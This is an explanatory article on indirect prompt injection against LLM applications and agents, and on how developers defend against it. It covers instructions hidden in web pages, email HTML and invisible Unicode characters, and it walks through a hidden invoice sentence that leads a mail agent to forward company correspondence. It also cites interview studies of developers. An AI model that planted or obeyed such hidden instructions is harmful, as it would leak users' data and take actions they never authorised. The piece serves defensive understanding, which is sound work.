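# How developers defend LLM applications against indirect prompt injection and hidden characters

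## How text from outsiders becomes an instruction to a model

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker writes text that reaches the model alongside the developer's instructions, and the model follows it as though it came from the developer or the user. In an indirect attack, the attacker puts an instruction in a web page, email or file for someone else's software to read, without using that software themselves. The instruction is sometimes in a form that a person looking at the page wouldn't notice.

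An LLM application is any program that sends text to a large language model and uses the reply, such as a translation site or a mail program that summarises messages. An application that can also take actions through tools, such as sending email or running code, is an agent. The context is everything the model receives at once, including the developer's instructions, the user's message, any retrieved content and the results that tools return.

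The term "prompt injection" comes from a September 2022 blog post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), which discussed examples Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence, and the model followed an instruction inside the sentence instead. Warning the model in the prompt that the text might contain such tricks did not help. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he knew how to beat many older kinds of exploit but had no reliable answer to this one. At that point most people assumed the attacker was the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) considered attacks by someone else, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection", and demonstrated the attack against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test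 applications built for the study.

### One stream of tokens

Willison's post describes a very simple context. The developer writes a fixed line asking for a translation from English to Spanish, the program adds the user's text to the end, and the whole string goes to the model. Later applications combine more pieces of text in the same way. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), u is the user's message, and d is a set of data segments such as retrieved documents, web pages, tool outputs and saved memories. The model is supposed to follow s and u and to treat d as material to work on.

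Nothing in the string enforces that. A tokenizer first splits the string into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each one with a number. The model turns each number into a list of values called an embedding and predicts the next token from the whole sequence. The word "send" gets the same number and the same starting embedding whether it comes from the developer's instructions or a stranger's email.

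Developers of current chat models use special markers to label each part of the context as system, user, assistant or tool. Vendors train the models to rank these roles, so that a model can use text from a tool in its answer without following instructions in that text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures how well this training works. The researchers built probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate which role it has assigned to each token. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in different role markers, so the probes could learn only from the markers, and then applied them to a short conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning passages scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct markers and 83% with all markers removed. When the researchers marked the whole conversation as user text, which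 should have reduced the score to zero, it was still 85%.

So the style of the text mattered more than its label. That case study covers one open-weight model and two turns of dialogue, but the team saw the same pattern in other models. Confusion about roles also affected behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model followed the injected instructions) rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

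### Who wrote the text, whose application reads it, and who is harmed

In a direct prompt injection, the user writes the text that tries to override the developer's instructions, and the harm usually falls on the developer. Willison's post describes an early case. In September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and strangers promptly got it to post embarrassing replies and disclose its own instructions. This made the company look foolish but did not harm the people typing.

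An indirect prompt injection involves at least two parties outside the software. An attacker writes the instruction, and a user runs the application without knowing the instruction is there. The harm falls on that user, their employer, or the people whose data the application can reach. In the notation of Damianakis and Psounis, the attacker's text is in one of the segments of d, not in u. This matters for defence because most of the measures developers usually apply to chatbots, such as logins, rate limits, terms of service and filters on what people type, are aimed at the user and don't affect an attacker who has no account.

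Both kinds differ from a jailbreak. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training, as when someone persuades a model outside any application to produce content that its makers trained it to refuse. An injection requires instructions from an application or a user that it can override. Getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection that breaks only the shop's rules.

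Authorship does not settle every case, though. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, imagine a document containing a sentence that asks the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. The sentence is content to summarize if the user has asked for a summary, but the same sentence is a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. A list of forbidden phrases therefore cannot define an injection, because the definition depends on the user's task as well as the text. It may also depend on the sender, since an emailed request for confidential financial details could be routine from a colleague and an attack from anyone else.

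### The routes in

An outsider can inject instructions through any channel they can write to, if its text ends up in the model's context. Greshake and colleagues described most of these channels in 2023, when few products had tools, and later work has mainly added to their list.

**Web pages** are the clearest case. A search assistant retrieves pages to answer a question, and an attacker only needs to own one of those pages or post on a site that publishes user comments. Greshake and colleagues point out that attackers could use ordinary search-engine optimisation to raise such a page in the rankings. They also tested the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page the user had open, and found that instructions on the page affected the model even when they were hidden from the user.

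With email, the attacker does not have to wait for a model to visit a web page. They send a message, and a spam filter, mail client or personal assistant processes it on arrival. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that calendar invitations and desktop notifications work the same way. Uploaded files often come from people with something to gain. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it.

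Many applications also keep a retrieval store, a searchable collection of documents such as company manuals or support tickets. A program picks passages that match the user's question and copies them into the context. An outsider who can get one document into the store can reach every user whose question matches it, possibly months later. Memory features have a similar weakness. Chang and colleagues observe that if an agent saves a note from a poisoned document, the note may come back in a later session as trusted guidance, with no record of its source.

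Tools bring in text at two points. Before the user types anything, the agent receives a written description of each tool so that the model can tell what the tool is for. After a call, the agent receives the results, which may contain anything the outside service holds. Descriptions written by the developer deserve the developer's authority. But when a third party supplies a tool through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside services, it also writes the description. Damianakis and Psounis, summarising several vendors' documents, put such descriptions on the bottom tier of authority, along with web pages, uploaded files and tool results.

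Code repositories can carry outsiders' text to a model because coding assistants read much more than the line the programmer is working on. They also read imported packages, comments and documentation files, which routinely come from strangers.

The last route goes through the user. Greshake and colleagues describe an exploit in which a website altered the text that a visitor copied from it, so that the visitor unknowingly pasted an instruction into ChatGPT. This case blurs the distinction between u and d, because the attacker's text arrives in an honest user's own message. Systems that label each piece of context by its origin nearly always label the user's message as trusted, but Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that one careless paste makes that label wrong.

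### Text that the model receives and the reader does not see

An injected instruction can be in plain text if people are unlikely to read it, as in a forty-page contract or on a web page that only the agent opens. Hiding the instruction removes the remaining chance that someone will see it. There are two kinds of hiding, and they require different countermeasures.

The first family uses markup or styling. A web page, an HTML email or a word-processor file contains more than it displays. Authors can leave code comments that browsers don't display, set white text on a white background, make a font too small to read, or place a paragraph outside the visible area. All of these have legitimate uses or origins. The characters are ordinary letters, and anyone who opens the page's source can read them. They are invisible only in the displayed version, so an application that extracts text without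 working out what a browser would display passes them to the model along with the rest. Chang and colleagues therefore call text hidden only relative to a particular view, such as the browser window.

The second family uses invisible characters. A text file is a sequence of numbers, called code points, and the Unicode standard assigns each one to a character. *Trojan Source*, by Boucher and Anderson, reports that Unicode then defined 143,859 characters across 154 scripts, plus emoji and many control characters. To render text on a screen, a program looks up each code point, carries out any control characters, and draws the shape that the font provides. Some code points have no shape, so they make the text longer without adding anything visible. They join or separate neighbouring letters in certain scripts, switch between left-to-right and right-to-left writing, or tell a program how to treat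 the character next to them.

Later experiments use tag characters, a block of invisible Unicode characters that correspond to the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. Most invisible characters can only sit between visible ones, but tag characters form an alphabet, so a run of them can spell out an invisible sentence.

Whether these characters are invisible depends on the program. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test of the 235 code points that Unicode classes as control or format characters. The researchers displayed each in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and removed any that produced a mark or disturbed the layout, which left 130. They warn that some of the 130 may well be visible in other software. Boucher and Anderson found that the characters controlling text direction survive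 copying and pasting in most browsers, editors and operating systems. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters, messages with invisible characters arrived intact over SMS and its successor RCS, and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

A model's tokenizer works on the code points of a text, not on its rendered form, so a character that is invisible on screen can still become one or more tokens. A screenshot in *Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021) shows Google Translate turning an English threat into an Italian expression of affection. The threat had 16 visible characters with invisible ones mixed in, and the counter under the input box read 31. Pajola and Conti also tested 12 commercial text services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft on hateful tweets altered in the same way, and found 11 vulnerable.

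A few months later, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, extended the method to four kinds of change that a reader cannot see: invisible characters, look-alike letters from other alphabets, control characters that reorder text, and control characters that delete it. A single change could noticeably worsen the output of a vulnerable translation or toxicity-detection system, and three could break most such systems. *Trojan Source* applied the reordering trick to program code, so that the code a human reviewer saw differed from the code the compiler (the program that turns code into software) processed. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, combines this work and treats text encoding as a shared component whose weaknesses pass into everything developers build on it.

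These early attacks garbled a system's input but did not give it instructions, because a 2021 translation service had no way to follow them. If a system does follow instructions, hidden characters can carry instructions to it. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tests whether models follow such hidden instructions, and it cites both the Cambridge work on encodings and Greshake and colleagues. Both kinds of attack involve the security problem that *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) identifies, which is that the text the model receives differs from the text the system should be checking.

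### An invoice, step by step

Suppose a clerk in an accounts department uses a mail assistant, an agent that can search the mailbox and read and send messages. Chang and colleagues use a similar case.

1. The attacker emails an invoice. The body of the message is HTML, and besides the supplier's name, the amount and the due date it contains one more sentence, in a style that mail programs do not display. The sentence asks for the invoice and the correspondence around it to go to an outside address.
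2. The clerk opens the message. The mail program renders the HTML, and the clerk sees an invoice.
3. The clerk types a request for a summary. Before doing anything else, the application runs that request past a detector, meaning a classifier or second model that screens text for injected instructions. The detector gets a short, harmless sentence from an honest employee and passes it.
4. The application fetches the email through its mail tool. It gets the stored message, not the picture on the clerk's screen, and converts the HTML into plain text. Unless the conversion drops whatever a mail program would not display, the extra sentence comes out as a line like any other.
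5. The application joins the developer's instructions, the clerk's request and the text of the email, marks the email as a tool result, and sends everything to the model. The clerk's words and the attacker's words are now in one string for the first time.
6. The model produces its next tokens. They may form a decent summary that leaves the sentence out, or one that mentions it, in which case the clerk finds out. Or they may form a call to the send tool with the outside address filled in.
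7. The application carries out the call, unless some rule in it blocks the call or it asks the clerk first.

The detector in step 3 worked correctly, but it examined a different piece of text while the attacker's sentence sat in the mailbox. A detector twice as accurate, run at the same point, would have passed the same request. Training the clerk to write more careful prompts wouldn't help either. A check can catch the sentence only if it runs after step 4, on the email itself. That is harder because business email is full of requests to send, pay, reply and forward, nearly all of them genuine. Treating outside senders as untrusted helps somewhat, but a real supplier may be on the trusted list, and an attacker may have got into the supplier's account.

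Human approval at step 7 can fail if the clerk decides by looking at the invoice again, because the rendered version doesn't show the hidden sentence. Approval only works if the screen shows the proposed action and the address it would go to.

Removing the send tool limits the harm but doesn't prevent the incident. An attacker could instead use the hidden sentence to tell the model to put a different bank account number in its summary, and the clerk might then use that number themselves. Greshake and colleagues listed false summaries among the threats in 2023, reasoning that people tend to rely on a model's confident summary of a document they haven't read closely.

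### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

A similar problem arose with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. For years, many websites built their queries by joining fixed text to whatever a visitor had typed into a form, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could get the database to run it. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the query with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately. The structure of the command is already fixed, so the database handles whatever the visitor types only as a value and cannot run it as a command.

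Willison drew the parallel in his original post and hoped for a similar fix that would let developers pass instructions to the model in one parameter and named blocks of data in others. In an April 2023 update, he wrote that this was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

The fullest official explanation of why a model can treat outsiders' text as an instruction is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, and published in December 2025. A database engine processes instructions and data differently: it carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in queries. The fix for SQL injection enforces this existing distinction. An LLM has no such distinction and only predicts the next token. David C argues that detecting injections, training models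 to prioritize instructions, and marking which parts of the input are data all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.

David C instead compares an LLM to a confused deputy, a program with privileges that somebody with fewer privileges tricks into using on their behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, typically by making it check whose authority it is acting on. David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", so developers should assume that some injections will succeed and should limit the damage they can do. One rule, which the paper takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. In the invoice case, the assistant would lose the power to forward company mail once it had opened a stranger's message. If an organisation cannot tolerate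 the remaining risk, an LLM may be the wrong tool for that job.

Narisetty and colleagues still compare prompt injection to SQL injection, as well as to buffer overflows (data that spills over into a program's control state) and cross-site scripting (a visitor's text that runs as code in someone else's browser). In each, one channel carries both control and data. They accept the difference David C insists on, explaining that SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, while natural language has nothing comparable. They conclude from the earlier attacks that trying to recognise malicious input failed and separating control from data structurally worked, and that for LLMs the separation will have to be outside the model. David C worries that developers who hear "SQL injection" will expect a complete fix and buy a product that promises one. In practice the two positions differ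 little for developers, since both recommend fixed, non-LLM checks on what the system may do.

### What the argument proves and what it leaves to experiment

David C argues from how models work and hedges his conclusion, saying it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. The step from "only the next token" to "no boundary" needs some care, because a system that predicts tokens can learn to respond differently to text inside a tool marker, and vendors train models to do this. The argument shows that no part of the model enforces the boundary, but it doesn't establish how strong the learned distinction is.

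Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the intuition into a theorem. Part of the proof asks how well anyone could tell trusted text from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal representations alone. Given equal numbers of each, the lowest possible error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 0 when they are distributed identically and 1 when they never overlap. Since the same words occur in instructions and in data, the starting embeddings overlap, TV falls short of 1, and some error is unavoidable. The rest of the proof adds that untrusted text feeds into the computation that decides on refusals and tool calls, and that a finite amount of training cannot certify good behaviour over an unlimited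 number of ways to encode the same content. Perfect prevention inside such a model is therefore out of reach.

The theorem is narrower than it sounds. The two sets overlap in the starting embeddings, but a model bases its decisions on later representations, which also reflect position, markers and surrounding text. The authors assume, but do not prove, that the sets overlap there too. They call the assumption mild, and the findings of Ye and colleagues give it some support. The theorem also leaves the size of the error open. A TV of 0.9 gives an error of 5% and a TV of 0.998 gives 0.1%, and only measurement can show which is closer for a given model. Finally, the authors prove that it is impossible to guarantee that a model's control decisions will stay the same when the same content arrives in a different encoding. This property covers invisible characters and look-alike letters, but it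 is less relevant to an instruction in plain English, which changes the content of the document. On the strict reading, a model could have the property and still obey every such instruction.

Pant and colleagues also list designs to which the theorem does not apply. These include models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, models whose architecture blocks untrusted text from reaching control decisions, and applications in which a separate program outside the model authorises every tool call. The first two would need new kinds of model, but developers can build the third today.

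Even an ordinary model separates instructions from data to some degree, and training and design can change how well it does so. *ASIDE* (2025) gives tokens in the data part of the context a different internal representation from tokens in the instruction part, and tests the result on 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The test inserts an unrelated instruction into one part or the other. A model scores well if it follows that instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. The simpler measures that most developers use, such as delimiters, role labels and written warnings, also provide only partial separation. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls them useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

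Narisetty and colleagues claim that defences inside the model offer "no guarantee", but add that this does not mean they always fail. Some hold known attacks to a low success rate. A defence can do well against known attacks and badly against adaptive ones, which the tester revises in response to that defence, so the two need separate measurements.

Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not fully protect an agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that hostile data can corrupt what an agent does even if the agent never follows an outside instruction, for example by supplying a false value that ends up in a tool call. An invoice with the wrong account number in ordinary, visible text contains no instruction, but an assistant that reads it accurately and prepares the payment will send the money to the wrong account.

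## What developers say about risks and about their users

In the invoice example, the mail assistant's detector screened the clerk's request but not the supplier's email. Developers' accounts of what worries them may help explain why someone would build an application that way. For *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 people in China who build AI agents on their own. The interviews covered security and privacy broadly, but did not address hidden characters or the difference between direct and indirect prompt injection. Any explanation of why developers neglect planted instructions is therefore an inference from what the interviewees said about their users and their work.

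### Twenty-eight people building agents on their own

Zhang and colleagues use "independent developer" to mean someone who starts a project without a client or employer and distributes it directly, often through a link in a chat group. The researchers recruited through people they knew and through advertisements on Rednote and WeChat, two Chinese social platforms. The advertisements ran between May and July, which must have been in 2025 or earlier because the paper appeared in June 2026. Eighty people answered a screening survey. The researchers excluded those who built agents for a company or startup, or whose product was not really an agent, and invited 28. All 28 took part, including 20 from Rednote and six from WeChat.

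The group was young, with 22 aged 35 or under. Eight were students, and the rest included engineers, researchers, two teachers and a news worker. Only one had a background in security or privacy. Their agents served healthcare, children's education, language learning, emotional support and property, among other areas. Thirteen had built their own software or called a model directly, while eight used low-code platforms such as Coze, which let people build agents with little programming.

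The interviews took place by video call and lasted 40 minutes on average. The interviewers started with open questions, such as what security issues the agent might involve, and named particular attacks only later, so they could distinguish the risks developers raised unprompted from those they recognised on hearing them. For prompt injection, they asked whether the agent might be vulnerable and gave the example of someone manipulating it through carefully crafted malicious inputs, which many people would take to mean typed inputs. Other questions covered web searches, external knowledge bases and third-party services, but were mostly about what user data might flow out. The interviewers had no scripted question about instructions coming back in.

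Four of the authors separately coded four transcripts, labelling passages by theme, then agreed on a common codebook and divided up the rest. They did not calculate how often independent coders agreed, because they considered such statistics inappropriate for this kind of interpretive work. A count of eight out of 28 therefore means that the team heard an idea in eight interviews, and is a poor basis for estimating how common the idea is among developers in general. The record-keeping also looks a little untidy, since some quotations are labelled P30 although the participant list stops at P28.

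The paper lists three limitations. Developers who volunteered may be more engaged than others, so the real situation could be worse than the paper reports. Developers who work under different laws may think differently. The findings also rely entirely on what developers said about their own conduct, without any inspection of the agents.

### Users as peers

Sixteen of the 28 developers saw themselves as peers of their users and regarded their projects as exploration or a labour of love. They judged risks by imagining how a user would feel. One left out a technically feasible camera feature because users would find it invasive. Another, who had made an emotional-support agent, told users that an administrator could read their chats and promised to avoid reading them whenever possible. The users generally seemed satisfied with that.

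This way of thinking also determined what counted as a risk. The developers talked about wrong answers in educational products, copyright trouble, hallucinations (false statements that models produce with apparent confidence), and a child who reads a book and then asks the agent how to make a bomb. Zhang and colleagues think much of this confuses a model's limitations with security risks. That seems a little harsh, because a dangerous answer to a child is a serious failure however it is classified, and the maker of a children's app is right to think of it early. The problem is that the developers left out other risks.

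The developers got their knowledge from news and social media, colleagues and lab mates, AI chatbots, and their users. One asked users whether they thought the models leaked their private information and what protection they would like. Another interviewed parents before building an agent for children. Five drew on experience in companies, and one developer mentioned company training on countering prompt injection. Twenty-one rarely read formal documents, such as privacy policies, before connecting a third-party service. One said reading the document would change nothing because the service was necessary anyway.

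### The attacks they could describe

One developer brought up prompt injection unasked and compared it to attacks on databases, much as Willison had in 2022. Eight recognised that somebody could attack an agent with crafted prompts, though it is unclear from the paper whether they include that developer. Eleven had not heard of threats such as model evasion (altering an input so that a model misjudges it), even after the interviewer named them.

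Zhang and colleagues call the developers "blind" to vulnerabilities such as prompt injection, which seems too strong given their own data. Sixteen participants mentioned risks of the kind listed in Google's Secure AI Framework, a published catalogue that includes prompt injection, and eight understood the basic idea of an attack by prompt. But few thought of such attacks first, which matters for someone deciding what to build on a free evening.

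In the examples the paper quotes, one developer feared that users would extract the agent's local knowledge, meaning the private material it draws on, and another feared that they would steal its prompts. Both are direct attacks, in which the user types the malicious input, and the developer would bear the loss.

One example is harder to classify. A developer had put a digital human, an animated presenter run by a model, on a livestream. A viewer posted a comment written to look like a privileged command, telling the presenter to behave like an animal, and it immediately did. If the viewer is the application's user, this is a direct injection, like the prank that strangers played on the recruitment bot in 2022. If the developer supplied the presenter to a shop that runs the stream, the shop is the user and the viewer is an outsider, so the injection is indirect. The text and the model are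 the same in both cases. Either way, the developer would do well to treat the comment feed as untrusted, and might learn to do so from such an incident without knowing the term "indirect".

Developers' behaviour also provides some evidence that they guard against their own users. People had created more than 3 million custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own instructions. Some builders add lines intended to stop users from extracting those instructions. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) reports tests in which 77.5% of the custom GPTs with such defences were still vulnerable to basic attempts. The defences nevertheless show that these builders had anticipated the attack. Builders who have put work into their instructions have an obvious reason to protect them, and can test the protection by typing into the chat box.

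### What they built, and what they left to others

Most of the 28 developers tried to protect people. Twenty-one reduced risk at the design stage, mainly by collecting less data or choosing established platforms and databases. Nine wrote their own methods for finding and removing sensitive details. Thirteen built safeguards by hand, including anonymisation modules, encryption code and fine-tuned models (models they had trained further on their own examples). They said they did this largely because a lack of security education had left them unaware of specialised tools.

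Hardly any of these measures would stop a planted instruction. Encryption protects a message from someone who intercepts it or copies the database, but the application has to decrypt the text before a model can use it, so any instruction in the text reaches the model intact. Anonymisation removes names and phone numbers but not instructions. These measures address the fear that the developer or a thief might expose what users have confided.

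Two precautions that developers took against ordinary malfunctions probably also helped against injection. Ten developers restricted their agents to fixed workflows because they did not trust a model that hallucinates to plan its own steps. An agent whose workflow has no sending step cannot forward an invoice, no matter who asks. Another developer worried that an agent unable to finish a task by ordinary means might search local files for database credentials, and gave it no access to certain classes of data. Neither precaution depends on knowing who the attacker is, or whether there is one. Both are close to David C's advice to limit the damage.

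Many of the developers began by accepting responsibility, since they worked alone and had nobody to pass it to. But ten of the 28 placed part of it on others: cloud providers for whatever happens on their servers, OpenAI because it is a bigger company, or users for how they use the agent. Nine postponed security work until the product grew or faced a concrete threat. Six had no controls on their own servers because they assumed that reputable services were secure by default.

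The paper mentions indirect injection once, in a recommendation that platforms give developers simulated environments to practise in. An example is a mock email service containing hidden malicious instructions, so that developers can watch their own agents leak data or take unauthorised actions.

### Developers who knew more and did little

Zhang and colleagues summarize earlier interview studies of people who build machine-learning systems. Kumar and colleagues found in 2020 that practitioners were unequipped to handle attacks on their models. Bieringer and colleagues reported in 2022 that practitioners often confused such attacks with traditional security threats. Mink and colleagues reported in 2023 that practitioners lacked institutional motivation and educational resources, and left the problem to the "security guys" or "the IT guys". The first of these studies came out two years before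 anyone used the term prompt injection. The studies are useful mainly as history, because they describe an old habit of treating security as someone else's job. Independent developers have no IT department, and those in China left the problem to their platforms.

Zhang and colleagues describe this earlier work somewhat inconsistently. Their review of it emphasises how little the practitioners knew, but they later cite the same three studies as documenting "broad threat awareness" to bring out what is new in their own findings. The contrast between uninformed independent developers and well-informed professionals is probably weaker than the second description implies.

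The better comparison is *We are not Future-ready*, for which Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 AI developers based in Europe between June and August 2024. The interviews were about privacy, and prompt injection was not among the main categories. Participants ranked five groups of risk by urgency. Harmful uses such as deepfakes came first, with an average rank of 2.72. Attacks that recover private training data from a model came last, with 3.28, and only one person ranked them first. Those averages are close together for 25 people, and Klymenko and colleagues stress how little the developers agreed.

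In explaining their rankings, five developers said that such attacks are difficult and uncommon. One of them added that most people have good intentions, so effort should go first to accidental harm, which affects that majority. Another expected many attacks on a public system but said they were not a big issue in more controlled environments. Some developers described a recent incident when they ranked a risk higher.

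These developers knew of many more protective techniques than the Chinese independents, but reported using few beyond familiar ones such as anonymisation. Part of the difference in knowledge comes from the method. Klymenko and colleagues sent participants the interview guide in advance and showed them lists of risks and remedies with short definitions, whereas Zhang and colleagues delayed using technical terms for as long as they could. The samples also differed, as 13 of the 25 Europeans had doctorates. Even allowing for these differences, the Europeans knew about more defences than they adopted.

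### Inside companies

Interviews in companies show the same distance for prompt injection itself. For *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 practitioners at eight companies for 90 to 120 minutes each. Eleven of the practitioners worked in the internet sector and nine in financial technology. All of them worked with the Model Context Protocol, one of the main channels for indirect injection.

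Among the internet practitioners, 80% named prompt injection and overstepped permissions as core risks, but only 20% reported any proactive defence, such as a detector for injected prompts. The others relied on access controls, audit logs and encryption. The access controls were often crude. Only 30% of teams could set fine-grained permissions for individual interfaces, and most just divided people into administrators and regular users. These figures are best read as "most" and "few" because their denominators are unclear, since 80% of 11 people would be 8.8 people. Chen and colleagues also report prompt injection as a single category, so it is unclear whether their interviewees had in mind a hostile user or a poisoned document.

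The financial companies, by contrast, avoided all connections to external services, and their staff saw almost no risk of outside attack. That is a fair conclusion for many attack routes, since an agent that never fetches web pages cannot read a malicious one. But these companies did connect models to internal systems for tracking tasks and sharing documents. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a ticket, a model can read an outsider's text without any external connection.

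*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners with 86 deployed systems, conducted between April and November 2025. The interviewed teams put output quality and correctness ahead of security, and managed risk mostly by restricting what the agent could do. Six teams allowed only read operations. Three ran agents in sandboxes, isolated copies of the live environment. One put its own limited interface between the agent and the production tools. Another gave the agent the same permissions as the user it served, but found that agents could bypass this restriction where tools and documents had conflicting permissions. Of the surveyed systems, 52% served employees, whom a company can identify and who can usually ask a colleague when something looks wrong.

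Pan and colleagues asked survey respondents to rank five groups of challenges, and 38% put core technical performance first. The ranking is limited evidence about security because no group covered security alone. One group combined resistance to manipulation with legacy systems and testing, and another combined privacy with regulation and user trust. Only 29 people contributed to the ranking. The interviews are stronger evidence that teams put quality first, and they also suggest why the teams felt able to do so.

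In a survey of 100 technical decision-makers, reported in VentureBeat's *openai admits that prompt injection is here to stay*, 34.7% said their organisations had deployed dedicated prompt injection defences. The rest had not bought any or could not confirm that they had. The survey counted products and did not measure risk. A company with no such product whose agents can only read, as was the case for six of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, could run less risk than one that had bought a filter and given its agent full access to the mail server.

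### Why the typed prompt might get the attention

None of these researchers set out to explain why developers would focus on direct prompts more than planted ones. The interviews suggest several reasons, though each may explain only a general shortage of security work rather than this difference.

Visibility probably explains much of this. When a user talks a bot into saying something absurd, other people see it and laugh or complain, and the developer hears about it. The livestream prank happened in front of an audience. An instruction hidden in an email may leave the user looking at an ordinary summary while the damage occurs elsewhere. The user then has nothing to report, so developers who learn about problems from their users hear nothing. The remarks that Klymenko and colleagues collected about recent incidents fit this explanation, but it remains a conjecture because nobody has counted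 the complaints developers receive and compared them with the defences they build.

Zhang and colleagues' title suggests user-centred thinking as the explanation. A developer who pictures a conversation between a user and an agent can easily forget outsiders, such as the author of a web page. But a developer who regards users as friends should also be slow to suspect them of attacks, and most of the safeguards in the study protected users from bad answers and from exposure of their data. The interviews therefore give much stronger support to the claim that these developers focused on users than to the claim that they focused on users' attacks. The second claim rests on eight people, at least some of whom probably had the idea only after an interviewer raised it.

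Developers who learn informally might also hear more about tricked chatbots than about poisoned documents in a company's retrieval store, because jokes about chatbots spread more easily on social media. This is a guess, since the paper names the platforms developers read but not the posts they see. Distributing products through chat groups removes one chance to correct this imbalance. Eleven of the 28 developers said their products received little or no legal or regulatory auditing, so no reviewer was likely to ask where the agent's text came from.

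Text from a well-known provider can contain an indirect prompt injection, even if it is reasonable to trust the provider to run its servers competently. One developer in the study used third-party scraping services, which collect text from web pages. An honest, well-run scraper delivers an attacker's page as accurately as any other, so its reputation offers no protection. A developer who assumes that reputable services are secure by default is therefore likely to leave tool results unchecked, while still seeing the need to check what strangers type.

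Nine developers mentioned a shortage of time, money or computing power, which explains why they did little but doesn't by itself explain what they chose to do. They may have chosen defenses that were quicker to build. A rule on one text box takes an afternoon, while tracing every document, search result and tool description that enters the context takes much longer. Hurried developers also tend to keep whatever protection their tools switch on by default.

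These explanations could all be true at once, and interviews are not well suited to ranking them. Researchers could rank them better with an experiment that gives two groups of developers the same application, shows one group a complaint about an abusive user and the other a report of a poisoned file, and records where each group puts its first check.

### When guarding only the typed prompt is sensible

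Some developers who ignore indirect injection are making a sound decision. One example is a person who has built a language tutor for a few hundred learners. The tutor's context contains only its fixed instructions and what the learner types, so in the notation of Damianakis and Psounis it consists of s and u, and d is empty. Outside text can enter the context only if a learner pastes it in. The tutor has no tools, so the worst result of a successful attack is a bad reply, usually shown to the learner who asked for it.

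The developer of that tutor should spend their few spare hours a week correcting wrong grammar explanations, preventing unsuitable answers to children and storing the chats safely. A detector for planted instructions would take time and money, would sometimes reject honest messages, and would have almost nothing to find. The priorities that Zhang and colleagues criticise are close to the right ones for this product. The same reasoning applies, with more caution, to a company tool that reads only documents written by its own staff.

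It is uncertain how many real applications are like this. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 34.5% of deployed systems retrieved persistent public data. In Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026), 98% of the agents scored combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to take outbound actions. Much of the gap may come from definitions. Help Net Security counts tickets, emails and documents among the external data that carry indirect injections. Pan and colleagues asked separately about databases, which 89.7% of systems took information from, and company databases contain a lot of text written by customers and suppliers. The 34.5% figure may therefore understate how many systems read outsiders' text. The two sources also cover different groups of agents, and neither figure describes agents in general.

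Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of their 28 agents read outside content, so it is unclear how many of those developers had good reason to set the problem aside. The nine who postponed security work planned to return to it when the product grew or a concrete threat appeared. That plan can work for abuse by users, which increases with the number of users and is easy to see. But a product is exposed to planted instructions as soon as the developer adds web search or file upload, however few users it has.

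## What guidance and products protect by default

Developers who add web search or file upload to an agent usually look up advice and install a plugin, framework or coding tool that somebody else has already configured. Either the advice or the default settings could lead them to check only the user's message. Published advice and product settings are easier to inspect than developers' recollections, but they show only what a developer could have read or switched on.

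### Three editions of one definition

Much of the advice on prompt injection goes back to OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security. Its lists have no legal force, but Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents, notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline. OWASP has ranked prompt injection first in all three editions of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, though its definition of the term has changed.

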